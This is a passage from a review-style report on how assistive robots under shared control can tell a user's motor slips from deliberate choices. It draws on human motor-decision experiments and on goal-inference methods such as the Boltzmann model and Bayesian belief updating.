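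This could be dangerous if a robot adds back the ideal shift. Suppose the unsteady person aims 5 millimetres left of the centre instead of the ideal 8. The robot adds 8 millimetres to the average landing point, so it places the target 3 millimetres to the right of its true centre, closer to the hazard.

### Does feedback help?

In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) asked whether people aim better when they see how they are doing. In the experiment, 120 psychology students made saccades, which are quick eye movements from one point to another, towards a bar. They won points for looking at one half of the bar and lost points for looking at the other. Both the rewards and the penalties grew towards the middle, and the penalties were twice as large, so the best place to look was just inside the winning half.

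The researchers divided the students into six groups. Three groups saw where their eyes had landed, and three saw their score. Within each set of three, one group received this feedback after every movement, one received a summary after every 30 movements, and one received a summary of the last 30 movements after each one.

The average student did well. Over the first 300 movements, the students' eyes landed an average of 0.84 degrees from the middle. The best distance was between 0.66 and 1.14 degrees, given as a range because it is uncertain how much of each student's scatter was motor error. Some students, however, took far too much risk, and others were far too cautious. Students who saw their score after every movement earned the most and differed least from one another. Even in that group, 47 per cent of movements landed on the risky side of the best range and 23 per cent on the cautious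 side.

For the next 300 movements, Wolf and colleagues added random errors to the feedback, so that the students would seem less accurate than they were. This moved the best aim point about a quarter of a degree further from the penalty, but the students shifted their aim by only 0.09 degrees, roughly a third of what was needed. *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning* cites earlier studies which found that people adjust accurately when altered visual feedback makes their movements seem more variable. Wolf and colleagues told the students that a different algorithm would now calculate where they had looked, so the students may have adjusted less because they blamed the equipment for the errors.

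Robot operators have good reason to blame the equipment too, since interfaces do add errors. But an error does the same damage whether the hand or the joystick caused it. If operators respond as these students did, they will leave too little room for errors that the interface adds. The experiment measured eye movements, so it gives only indirect evidence about people using a joystick.

The best target to aim for changes as people improve with practice. In *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning*, eight people slid a virtual puck towards a target and could switch to smaller, more valuable targets, but never back to a larger one. They allowed for how much they were likely to improve when choosing targets, but earned an average of 563 points, when the best sequence of choices would have earned 618.

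People care about effort, but all these comparisons assume that they want only what the experimenter rewards. In a task described by Wolpert and Landy, participants used two fingers to produce a set amount of force, and they gave much more weight to reducing effort than to reducing variability. A person who finds a joystick tiring may therefore accept some clumsiness to save effort. A robot that counted only misses would judge that person's movements to be badly planned.

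### Movements aimed between two goals

People sometimes aim at a place they do not want to reach. When they have to start moving before they know which of two targets is the right one, they often head between the two. A robot can mistake this for a poorly aimed reach for one target or an accurate reach for something in the middle.

Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) argue in *Hedging Your Bets* that such movements are deliberate. They trained people to start a reach on the last of four tones. In 30 per cent of trials, the target jumped shortly before the reach began. When it jumped by 45 degrees, a typical participant headed for the old position if they started moving within 200 milliseconds of the jump, and for the new one if they started after 350 milliseconds. Between those times, the direction shifted gradually from the old position to the new one. When the target jumped by 135 degrees,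 the direction switched abruptly at about 350 milliseconds, and few reaches started out towards a point between the two positions.

Haith and colleagues explain this with a model in which the person is briefly unsure whether the target has jumped. The model weights the penalty for missing each possible target by the probability that it is the real one, adds a penalty for effort, and finds the movement with the lowest total. If the targets are close together, initially aiming between them brings the hand nearer to both and leaves time to decide, but if they are far apart, it is better to commit to one.

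Alternatively, the brain might prepare a movement to each target and blend the two by accident. Similar movements may blend more easily, which would also explain why the effect is stronger for nearby targets. To test this, the researchers kept the targets 45 degrees apart and put a virtual barrier between them. The two movements were as similar as before, but setting off between the targets now led to a collision. People made far fewer intermediate movements and switched direction more abruptly.

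Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, used movement speed to test the explanations. Sixteen people reached towards pairs of targets and learned which was correct only after they had started moving. Hedging should be more common in slow movements, because only these leave time to change direction after learning the correct target, whereas accidental blending should not depend on speed.

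| | Slow reaches | Fast reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Success when aiming between the targets | 74.5% | 34.9% |
| Success when aiming at one target | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| How often people aimed between them | 75.6% | 15.7% |

People mostly hedged when it helped and otherwise committed to one target. The same pattern appeared in another experiment where they had less time to prepare, which should have made blending harder to avoid. Some participants never hedged, which is difficult to explain if blending is automatic.

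Stewart and colleagues found evidence for the blending account by placing an obstacle on the way to one of two targets. People's intermediate movements shifted away from the obstacle, even though it did not block them. The researchers concluded that people were averaging a detour around the obstacle with a direct path to the other target. Wong and Haith reply that the obstacle made one target harder to reach and therefore less attractive, so a person with a single plan would also lean towards the other.

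Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017), in *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization*, tested whether people who are unsure of their target blend two movement plans or form a single one. Participants held an object while they reached, and a robotic device pulled on it whenever it moved left or right. Reaching for either target therefore needed a tight grip, but moving straight ahead needed only a light one. If people blended the plans for the two targets, they would grip tightly even when moving straight ahead, because both plans include a tight grip. The results favoured a single plan suited to the movement people made.

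The evidence leans towards deliberate hedging, at least in these tasks, but *Different planning policies for the initial movement velocity* (2022) describes the cause as still under debate. Whether a person hedges or commits under uncertainty is related to how strongly they seek risk and reward, according to *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success* (2022).

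If people hedge, a movement aimed between two targets is an intended command from someone who has not yet chosen a goal. If the brain blends two plans by accident, the movement is closer to a motor error. Either way, a robot would be wrong to treat the point between the targets as the goal. Suppose a jar stands between the cup and the bottle, and the user steers towards the jar while deciding which of the other two they want. A robot that helped them reach the jar would leave them less time to decide.

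### Changes of mind

A person may also start moving towards one goal and then choose another. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, studied this with four people, who had trained for weeks. Each watched a cloud of moving dots and reached for a target on the left or right to show which way the dots were drifting. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved, but people still sometimes started towards one target, then turned and finished at the other.

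These reversals are possible because the brain takes time to process what the eyes see. When the hand starts to move, about 400 milliseconds' worth of information is still being processed, too late to affect the first choice but in time to reverse it. In the model the researchers used, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, which triggers the first movement. If the late evidence then reaches a threshold on the opposite side, the person reverses.

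When the targets were close together, the four participants changed their minds in 1 to 5 per cent of trials. When the targets were further apart and changing their minds took more effort, three of them did so less often, by up to 90 per cent. Most changes of mind corrected a wrong first choice.

*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues, 2025) reports more frequent changes of mind. Patients with epilepsy judged similar dots and answered with a computer mouse. They reversed their choice in 9.64 per cent of trials, although nobody hurried them. The dots stayed on the screen while the patients moved the mouse, so they could keep gathering evidence. Both studies used dots that were hard to judge, and changes of mind may be much rarer when someone reaches for a cup in plain view.

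The experimenters knew the right answer in every trial, but they inferred each person's first choice from the start of the movement. If someone's hand slipped towards the wrong target and they corrected it, the record would look the same as a change of mind. The pattern of reversals suggests that most were not slips. Slips should be about as likely when the dots are easy to judge as when they are hard, but Burk and colleagues found that reversals tended to be most common when the motion was weakest. A robot that has recorded only one reversal cannot make this comparison.

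A disturbance to the arm can also lead to a real change of mind. In *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) asked 16 people to reach for a wide target that offered rewards at both ends. In a third of the trials, a robotic device pushed the arm sideways during the reach. Twelve of the 16 sometimes switched ends after a push, and they did so more often when the push was strong or the arm was moving slowly. They were also more likely to switch when both ends offered the same reward than when switching meant giving up a larger one. This suggests that they were reconsidering their choice, although the experimenters had reminded them that they might need to change their minds.

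A jerk of the hand could have the same effect at the kitchen table. Suppose a user is steering a robot arm towards one of two identical cups, and a jerk carries the arm towards the other. The user may decide that the second cup will do just as well. A robot that recognised the jerk as a motor error and steered back to the first cup would be right about the error, but it would move the arm away from the cup the user now wants.

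## How do people tell their own slips from their own bad choices?

When a user's hand jerks and sends a robot arm towards the wrong cup, the user may know at once that it was a slip, but the robot has to infer it. People need to tell slips from bad choices to learn from failure. McDougle, Boggess and colleagues (2016), in *Credit assignment in movement-dependent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a diner who knocks over her coffee. She should blame her coordination, not like coffee any less. If she had picked up the cup cleanly and found the coffee stale, she would have reason to order something else. After a failure, a person has to work out whether the choice or the movement was wrong, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

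### The same gamble by key and by hand

McDougle and colleagues studied the problem with a two-armed bandit, a game in which people repeatedly choose between two targets with uncertain rewards. One target gave small rewards often, and the other gave large rewards rarely. For example, one might give 10 points nine times in ten and the other 90 points once in ten, so both averaged 9 points. The odds and rewards changed over 600 trials, and the targets swapped roles several times, but their average values always matched. Because no strategy earned more on average than another, a preference for one target showed how people reacted to misses.

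Sixty healthy young adults played in three groups of 20:

| Group | What people were told about misses | What they saw after a miss | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | They had no control over them | The target changed colour | Safe target |
| Reach with cursor | They came from inaccurate reaches | A cursor outside the target | Risky target |
| Reach without cursor | They came from inaccurate reaches | The target changed colour | Neither |

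People who pressed keys avoided the target that often led to misses, but people who saw their reaches miss kept going back to it for the large payoff.

Only some of the misses were real. The experimenters had fixed the sequence of hits and misses in advance, and when the result of a reach did not match it, they shifted the cursor slightly. In questionnaires afterwards, participants showed no sign of having noticed. After a false miss, they adjusted their next reach in the direction opposite to the error shown on the screen, by about 43 per cent of its size. The experimenters inferred each choice from the direction of the reach, which was safe enough because the targets were 30 centimetres apart.

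### How a miss changes a preference

McDougle and colleagues explain these preferences with a gating model, in which a motor error partly blocks learning about the option the person chose. The person keeps an estimate of what each target is worth and updates it after every trial:

prediction error = points received − old value

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The model has one learning rate for hits and another for misses. Suppose someone expects 40 points from a target but misses and receives nothing, so the prediction error is −40. With a high learning rate of 0.6 for misses, the target's value falls to 16 points. With a low rate of 0.03, it falls only to 38.8, because the person has blamed the miss on something other than the target.

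Over many trials, a target's value settles where the average rise from hits balances the average fall from misses. If a hit has probability p and pays R points, that value is:

p × hit rate × R ÷ (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × miss rate)

With a hit rate of 0.3, the two targets in the example settle at these values:

| Miss rate | Safe target (10 points, 90% hits) | Risky target (90 points, 10% hits) |
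|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.03 | 9.9 | 47.4 |

Although both targets are worth 9 points, a high miss rate therefore makes the safe one look better, and a low miss rate makes the risky one look much better. When the researchers fitted the model to people's choices, the miss rate was high for key presses, lower for reaches and very low for reaches with a cursor. The hit rate was similar in all three groups.

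McDougle and colleagues also tested an alternative to the gating model, called the probability model. It separately estimates the person's chance of hitting a target and the reward for a hit, then multiplies them to get the target's value. A miss lowers the estimated chance of a hit but not the estimated reward. The probability model fitted better for key presses and for reaches without a cursor, while the gating model fitted better for reaches with a cursor. A combination of the two also fitted well, and the researchers suspect that people use both.

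### An error signal or a belief?

People learn less from a miss when they blame it on their movement, and there are two possible explanations. One is the sensory prediction error, the difference between what a person expected to see and feel from a movement and what they saw and felt. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is thought to compute this difference. The other is the sense of agency, which in these studies means the belief that success depends on one's own accuracy.

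In their second experiment, McDougle and colleagues varied this belief. Forty people either pressed keys or reached with a cursor, and the researchers told half of each group that they controlled the hits and misses and the other half that they did not. The instructions led people who thought they were in control to reach more slowly, and led some of those pressing keys to try different ways of pressing them. But whatever they had been told, people who pressed keys still favoured the safe target and people who reached still favoured the risky one, which suggested an automatic process.

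A third experiment tested the cerebellum's role. Ten people with cerebellar degeneration, which impairs coordination, and ten healthy people of similar age played all three versions of the game. The healthy group's preferences changed between versions as before, while the patients preferred the safe target in every version. This is weak evidence because the overall test of whether the versions affected the two groups differently was not significant, although a planned comparison found a significant difference between the groups in the version with a cursor. The patients also often miss what they aim for in daily life, so they may have preferred the safe target because they expected to miss.

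Parvin, McDougle and colleagues (2018), in *Credit assignment in a motor decision making task is influenced by agency*, tested the two candidates again and reached the opposite conclusion. In their first experiment, 60 people reached for targets with a cursor. For one group, the cursor appeared two seconds late. In a separate test, this delay prevented people from adapting their reaches, so it presumably weakened the sensory prediction error. This group still preferred the risky target, though somewhat less than people who saw the cursor at once. A third group saw the cursor at once but waited two extra seconds before the next trial, and their preference was weaker too. The time between choices therefore explains the weaker preference better than the strength of the error signal.

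The second experiment separated the effect of what people believed about their misses from the effect of seeing an error signal. Eighty people reached for targets without seeing how accurate they were. Half were told that misses came from inaccurate reaches, and half that the target sometimes gave no reward. In each half, some people also saw a cursor after every miss, always at the same point midway between the targets. These people knew that the cursor had nothing to do with their reach, but their reaches still shifted away from it over the session, as they would after a real error.

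This misleading error signal had no detectable effect on which target people chose, but their belief about what caused the failures did. People who blamed the target preferred the safe target, while those who blamed their own reaches showed no consistent preference. Parvin and colleagues suggest that people treat their own misses as random, so that one miss is little help in predicting the next, but treat a target's failure to give a reward as likely to happen again.

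In the 2016 experiment, where the instructions made no difference, the cursor landed near the chosen target and moved with the person's hand. Parvin and colleagues think this may have convinced people that they were in control, whatever they had been told. That experiment also had only 10 people in each group, half as many as the later one, so a real effect was more likely to go undetected.

It is still unclear whether the cerebellum helps people tell their slips from their bad choices. Therrien and Wong (2022), in *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently*, argue that sensory prediction errors could solve the credit assignment problem because they show whether a movement went as intended. They cite an experiment in which people with cerebellar degeneration learned to adjust their reaches from reports of success or failure, but more slowly than healthy people did.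 After a success, a learner should repeat the variations they chose and ignore the accidental ones. In the model Therrien and Wong describe, the patients attributed too much of their variation to accident, so they learned too little from their successes.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In Parvin and colleagues' second experiment, people knew that the cursor carried no information about their reach. The result shows that an error signal does not automatically change people's choices, but people may still use an informative one to help judge whether they missed. That would fit a comparison between the two 2018 experiments, in which people who thought they were in control preferred the risky target more strongly when they could see where their reaches had landed.

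### What happens in the brain

In the experiments so far, each person faced only one explanation for failure at a time. McDougle, Butcher and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Signatures of Prediction Errors in a Decision-Making Task*, mixed motor errors with failures to pay. Twenty-four people lay in a brain scanner and used a tablet to reach for one of three slot machines on a screen. Each machine paid 10 cents on 40 per cent of trials, but the mix of failures differed. One machine produced misses on 50 per cent of trials and unpaid hits on 10 per cent, another did the reverse, and the third produced 30 per cent of each. The researchers called an unpaid hit a selection error, although it was bad luck, since the machines paid equally and no other choice would have been better.

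People switched to another machine more often after a hit that paid nothing than after a miss, which also paid nothing. They were also more likely to stay with a machine after a large miss than after a small one, perhaps because a large miss was easier to attribute to a movement error.

The researchers had usable scans from 20 people. They looked at the striatum, a region deep in the brain whose activity tracks reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards. Activity there tracked these errors after payments and unpaid hits, but not reliably after misses. This fits the gating model, in which a miss teaches the person little about the option's value.

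However, the experimenters altered the cursor's position on 58 per cent of trials. When asked afterwards how much they had controlled the cursor, participants answered near the middle of the scale. Some may have discounted misses because they distrusted the feedback. The researchers found no sign that people responded differently to true and altered feedback, but they had too few trials to check this in the brain data for misses. They also leave open whether people would discount a failure in the same way if an outside force had knocked their hand. That matters for teleoperation, where a faulty joystick can ruin a well-executed movement.

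In *Distinct Neural Signatures of Outcome Monitoring After Selection and Execution Errors* (2022), Mushtaq, McDougle and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 29 people playing a similar game, in which each person made 400 choices. Participants switched after 66 per cent of unrewarded hits but only 42 per cent of misses. They also switched after 55 per cent of rewards, so some switching was probably exploration and had little to do with disappointment.

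Mushtaq and colleagues measured the feedback-related negativity, a dip in brain activity about a quarter of a second after people learn a result. Many researchers take it as a sign of a reward prediction error, so the team expected a smaller dip after misses than after unpaid hits, but they found a larger one. The size of the dip was related to how readily people switched choices after unpaid hits, but not after misses. The brain evidently registered the misses strongly, even though people were less inclined to change their choice afterward.

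### When nobody labels the error

These experiments show more about how people use a diagnosis than about how they reach one. Participants could tell from the cursor, the colour of the target or the instructions whether to blame their movement, but someone steering a robot gets no such cue.

In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge for themselves, after each result, whether it reflected their skill or chance. Sixty-six people had 800 milliseconds for each attempt to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. In some periods they succeeded if they hit close enough to the mole's centre, and in others success was random. The periods changed without warning, after 28 trials on average. The errors were real, and the researchers knew the target and the true cause of each result.

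Participants were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Okamoto and colleagues then excluded 15 people, most of whom either did no better than chance or always gave the same confidence rating. The other 51 tended to credit successes to skill and blame failures on chance. When results did depend on skill, they judged the cause less accurately after failures than after successes. In the researchers' model, this comes partly from people's distorted view of their own ability and partly from their giving successes more weight than failures.

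In the task, people had to separate skill from chance, rather than wrong choices from wrong movements. Even so, the result suggests caution about a robot that asks, "Did you mean to do that, or did I get it wrong?", because users may blame the robot for their own slips. Their next action may be more informative than their answer. Okamoto and colleagues' participants hit closer to the centre after a failure than after a success, even when they had just attributed the result to chance.

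### What a robot can borrow

A robot can apply the idea behind the gating model by giving a command less weight as evidence of the user's goal when a motor error is likely. At the kitchen table, one push towards the bottle from the steady-handed user made it 90 per cent likely that the bottle was the goal.

Now suppose the same push comes during a muscle spasm, when nine commands in ten are involuntary and go towards either object equally often. The earlier likelihoods, 0.80 for the bottle and 0.01 for the cup, apply only to the remaining tenth. The likelihood of the push is now 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 if the user wants the bottle, and 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if they want the cup. These are so close that the push raises the probability that the user wants the bottle only from 10 to 12 per cent.

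The experiments do not show how heavily a robot should discount a user's commands. The options were equally valuable, so people lost nothing by ignoring misses. When options differ in value, ignoring misses could lead to bad choices. In the worked example, a low miss rate made a target worth 9 points look worth 47. A robot that discounted commands as heavily as people discounted misses could ignore a user who keeps pushing towards the bottle on purpose. The probability model suggests a safer design, in which the robot separately estimates what the user wants and how often their commands are slips.

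Designers can also give the robot some of the background knowledge that shaped people's choices in Parvin and colleagues' experiment. For instance, they can tell it which controls a user finds difficult or when the connection is slow.

The person's internal signals are harder to replace. According to Therrien and Wong, the brain uses a copy of the outgoing motor command to predict what a movement should feel and look like. If someone is told to reach away from a target but reaches accurately towards it, they have failed at the task, but there is no sensory prediction error because the movement went as planned. There would have been one if their hand had slipped. A robot that can't read the user's brain signals has only the measured command, so it would have to guess the intended command before making the same comparison.

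## What do standard methods of goal inference make of an error?

Most shared-autonomy systems infer the operator's goal directly from the measured command, without first trying to recover the command the operator intended. They use a general model of how people choose actions, which allows for errors but treats every error as a poor choice.

### The Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model assumes that a person chooses actions with probability rising exponentially with their value:

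P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for that goal) ÷ (sum of the same term over all possible actions)

An action's value could be the time it saves or the negative of the distance remaining after it. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best one.

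Suppose a user can push left or right, and pushing left would delay them by one second. With β = 1, the model predicts that they push right 73 per cent of the time. With β = 3, it predicts 95 per cent. It also predicts 95 per cent with β = 1 if pushing left delays them by three seconds, because the prediction depends only on the product of β and the delay.

### Updating the belief

Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, put this model inside a recursive Bayesian filter, which applies Bayes' rule again as new data arrive. They used it with a joystick and an assistive robot arm. After starting with equal probabilities, the filter repeats three steps:

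1. Move a little probability from each goal to the others, in case the user has changed their mind. Jain and Argall moved 10 per cent.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to the new observations, which are the arm's distance from each goal and how closely the user's command lines up with the robot's own route there.
3. Subtract the second-highest probability from the highest. This lead is the robot's confidence.

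The robot gives no help until the lead passes 30 percentage points. Its share of control then rises with the lead, up to 70 per cent.

Twelve able-bodied novices tested the system. They made real errors, and Jain and Argall had assigned the goals, so they knew what each participant was trying to reach. On some trials participants switched goals and pressed a button to mark the moment. People finished faster with help than without it, and faster still when the filter used their commands as well as distance. An older method, which judged the path as a whole, often assigned high confidence to the wrong goal after a switch. Nobody recorded the intended commands, so the results do not show how the filter handled slips in particular.

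### From belief to assistance

The weighted average of human and robot commands described at the start of this report is called policy blending. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) proposed that the robot's share should depend on how good its prediction of the user's goal is. They compared timid assistance, which keeps the robot's share small even when its confidence is high, with aggressive assistance, which can make that share large even when confidence is low. Users preferred aggressive assistance on tasks that were very hard to do alone, and timid assistance when the robot had predicted the wrong goal.

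They also noticed that aggressive help after a wrong prediction spoils the data a robot might learn from. The user starts fighting the robot, so the recorded path reflects the struggle as well as the user's goal.

A robot that waits until it is confident of the goal gives no help before then, even when some movements would be useful whichever goal is correct. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats assistance as a planning problem with a hidden goal. An exact solution would have to consider every belief the robot might hold after every possible future command, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimisation instead scores each robot action as though the true goal would become known immediately afterwards. It averages each action's scores over the goals, weighted by the current belief, and picks the action with the best average.

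Suppose the cup is 20 degrees to the left of the arm's heading, the bottle is 20 degrees to the right at the same distance, and the arm moves in the direction that most quickly reduces its expected distance to the goal. When the two goals are equally likely, the arm moves straight ahead, which brings it closer to both. If a slip raises the probability of the bottle to 80 per cent, the arm heads 12 degrees to the right. At 98 per cent it heads 19 degrees to the right, almost directly at the bottle. A slip therefore turns the arm immediately, but only slightly if neither goal becomes nearly certain.

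In a user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input using this method than using a standard one that predicts a goal and then blends the user's input with the robot's. Their opinions were mixed because they gave up some control for the extra speed. This method assumes that the goal is about to become known, so it assigns no value to having the robot pause to see what the user does next.

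*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) tested goal inference and blending with especially noisy commands. Two people with tetraplegia steered a robot arm through electrodes implanted in their brains. Their errors were real, and in the test with two objects an experimenter indicated which one to grasp. Assistance improved their performance and made some previously impossible tasks possible. When the user's command differed greatly from the robot's plan, the system handed back control so that the user could depart from the plan. This protects users when the robot infers the wrong goal, but a large involuntary command would also trigger it.

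### One parameter for two kinds of error

Jain and Argall fitted a single β to data from a pilot experiment, intending it to account for the limits of the interface, cognitive and physical impairments, and distractions. But that one β has to describe both how well a person chooses and how accurately their body carries out the choice.

Suppose a user always chooses to push straight towards the cup, but their hand jerks left in one push out of ten and right in one push out of ten. A push to the left causes a one-second detour. A push to the right knocks over a glass, which the user would accept a ten-second delay to avoid.

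| Command | True rate | Boltzmann model, β = 2 | Boltzmann model, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 80% | 88% | 51% |
| Detour | 10% | 12% | 42% |
| Knock over the glass | 10% | 2 in a billion | 7% |

With β = 2, the model is nearly right about the detour but treats the accident as practically impossible. When the accident happens, almost any other goal, including the glass, will look like a better explanation. With β = 0.2, the model is closer on the accident, but it predicts the user will choose the detour nearly as often as the direct route, so the robot learns little from a well-aimed push.

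No other value of β solves the problem. Under the model, the detour is exp(9β) times as likely as the accident. The two are therefore equally likely only when β = 0, which would mean the user pushes at random.

Assuming that worse errors are rarer is reasonable for choices, since the worse an option is, the more reason people have to avoid it. The assumption also holds for some motor errors, because people aim away from hazards, as the pointing experiments showed. But it doesn't hold for muscle spasms, which are no less frequent when there is a glass in the way.

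Designers often value a command by how closely it points toward the goal rather than by the harm it would do. A command that points directly away from the goal then has the lowest value, so the model assigns it the lowest probability of any error. Yet people can easily produce such a command by pressing the wrong switch or forgetting which mode they are in.

A designer can avoid the conflict by giving slips their own probability, however bad their consequences, as in the earlier muscle-spasm calculation. An input distortion model does this in more detail.

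### One slip between two goals

The slip rate a robot assumes affects when it starts to help, as well as what it believes. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely at first, and the robot starts to help when the probability of either reaches 90 per cent. The user wants A, and their presses go the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. Their first press goes towards B by accident, and all their later presses go towards A.

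| | Belief in A if the robot assumes 2% slips | Belief in A if the robot assumes 20% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Before any press | 50% | 50% |
| After the slip towards B | 2% | 20% |
| After one press towards A | 50% | 50% |
| After two presses towards A | 98% | 80% |
| After three presses towards A | 99.96% | 94% |

If the robot assumes an error rate of 2 per cent, a press towards B is 49 times as likely from someone who wants B as from someone who wants A. One slip raises its belief in B to 98 per cent, and it starts driving the arm the wrong way. If it uses the true rate of 20 per cent, the press is only four times as likely. Its belief in B reaches 80 per cent, so it waits, but the user must then press towards A three times before it helps.

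If this user's slips are independent of one another, the robot that assumes 2 per cent will always act on the first press and will start towards the wrong goal in 20 per cent of tasks. The robot that assumes 20 per cent will wait until presses in one direction outnumber those in the other by two. It will start towards the wrong goal in 6 per cent of tasks, but will need 2.9 presses on average.

With the more cautious robot, a steady user who slips 2 per cent of the time would need only about one extra press per task. Overestimating the slip rate is therefore often safer than underestimating it, especially as Jain and Argall warn that help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help. However, an extra press matters more to someone who has to make each one with a hard puff of breath.

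Even with the correct slip rate, the robot becomes overconfident if it counts one slip several times. An interface may sample a press many times before the user lets go. If it records the slip as five samples and the filter treats them as independent, the odds for B become 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1. The belief in B rises to 99.9 per cent, as if this user slipped in only one press in a thousand.

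Jain and Argall smoothed the user's input with a two-second moving average, which weakens a brief jerk. But the jerk stays in every average for the next two seconds, so successive inputs to the filter still contain the same error. A designer could instead update the belief once per press, or take the fifth root of each sample's likelihood so that five samples count as one.

The filter's allowance for changes of mind helps it recover from a slip. Suppose a robot assumes that 2 per cent of presses are slips, and a slip has left it 98 per cent sure of B. Without the allowance, one press towards A brings the probability of A to 50 per cent. If the filter moves 10 per cent of each goal's probability to the other between updates, the same press brings it to 87 per cent. This amounts to inferring that the user briefly wanted B and then changed their mind. The allowance does not prevent the wrong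 help after the slip, and it also weakens the robot's belief in the right goal when the user presses steadily towards it.

### What current systems have kept and replaced

Many current systems still update probabilities over goals and let them govern the robot's share of control. They differ in what they use as evidence and how they turn the belief into help. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, kept the recursive update but replaced the Boltzmann likelihood with bell curves for the user's commands and gaze. They also added a smoothing term, which amounts to this rule before the probabilities are rescaled:

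new belief = old belief × (0.2 + 0.8 × likelihood)

The term limits the effect of a slip. If likelihoods run from 0 to 1, no single observation can favour one goal over another by more than five to one. With equal priors, a slip lasting one observation could therefore raise the belief in the wrong goal to at most 83 per cent. But the limit applies to each observation separately, so a longer slip can still push the belief much higher.

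Gaze is useful because the hand can jerk without the eyes moving. If a user pushes towards the bottle while looking at the cup, the robot has a reason to doubt the push. But if the user has forgotten that they already took their tablet, their hand and eyes will both point to the bottle, so gaze won't reveal the mistake.

Genua and colleagues also replaced the threshold for help with entropy, a measure of how evenly the belief is spread over the goals. With two goals, a belief of 80 per cent in one of them gives the robot's prediction a weight of 0.28, and a belief of 98 per cent gives it a weight of 0.86. Help therefore grows gradually, but because entropy does not measure whether the belief is correct, the robot helps just as much when it is confident in the wrong goal.

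Twenty people with an average age of 22 tested the system by picking three items from a container in a set order. They made real errors while pursuing known goals. The system cut retrieval time by at least 61 per cent compared with two earlier methods. Both relied on distance to the target, which does little to distinguish objects that are close together, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from entropy and how much from gaze.

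*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a system that keeps both the Boltzmann likelihood and the weighted average. Its main change is that the robot learns to decide how much to help based on the whole belief and nearby obstacles, where earlier systems used fixed rules. Success rates were 6.3 per cent higher than with earlier methods. Training also adjusts the inference according to how well the task goes, so in principle it could correct a poor assumption about slips. But the training used simulated human actions, so this would work only if the simulated users slipped the way real users do.

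Earlier planning methods assumed that the robot knew the possible goals, how the user chose commands and what effect every action would have. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) relaxed all three assumptions. The system in *GUIDER* (2026) separates inference from assistance. It assigns probabilities to the feasible grasps in a scene, and designers can use these with different rules for helping.

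In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed list of goals with objects found by a camera on the robot's wrist. They kept confidence-based blending, but calculated confidence from scratch each time, using the user's current command and the arm's distance from each object. A jerk therefore affects the robot's confidence only while it lasts, unless it leaves the arm closer to the wrong object.

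Eighteen people recruited on a university campus tested the camera-based system, making real errors on set tasks. In one task, the target was missing from the list given to a comparison system. Users rated their frustration with that system at 5.28 out of 7, against 2.11 with the camera-based system and 1.61 with no help. Three of the 18 preferred to work without help in every task.

All these systems can still infer the wrong goal after a slip, and the user can correct the robot sooner if they can see which goal it has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its inferred goal obvious, even if another path would be more efficient.

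### Separating errors in the goal, the plan and the action

Alanqary and colleagues did not rely on β to cover every error. The goal, plan and action errors of their simulated agents work as follows:

- **Goal:** the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as the misspelling "paer" for "pear".
- **Plan:** the agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and it may judge imperfectly which steps are promising.
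- **Action:** with a fixed probability, the agent carries out a random action instead of the planned one, whatever the cost.

To infer the goal, a computer simulates many possible combinations of goal, plan and error, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent has done so far. In this model, a slip that sets the agent back a lot can be as likely as one that sets it back a little, a pattern the Boltzmann model cannot represent.

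The experiments tested whether the model reached the same conclusions as people. Participants recruited online watched animations of an agent pursuing a goal, which paused at intervals so that they could say what they thought the goal was. The agent's mistakes were designed for the experiments, so the true goal and the intended kind of error were both known, but no human made a motor error.

In the first experiment, 18 people watched an agent try to reach one of three gems in a maze with locked doors. In one animation, the agent wanted the red gem but used up a key it needed later, so it could no longer reach the gem. People recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The Boltzmann model instead assigned more probability to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without a key. The model assumes perfect planning, so it cannot account for an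 agent that wants the red gem but makes it unreachable.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", they inferred that it wanted "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", because the agent could turn "paer" into "reap" in fewer steps.

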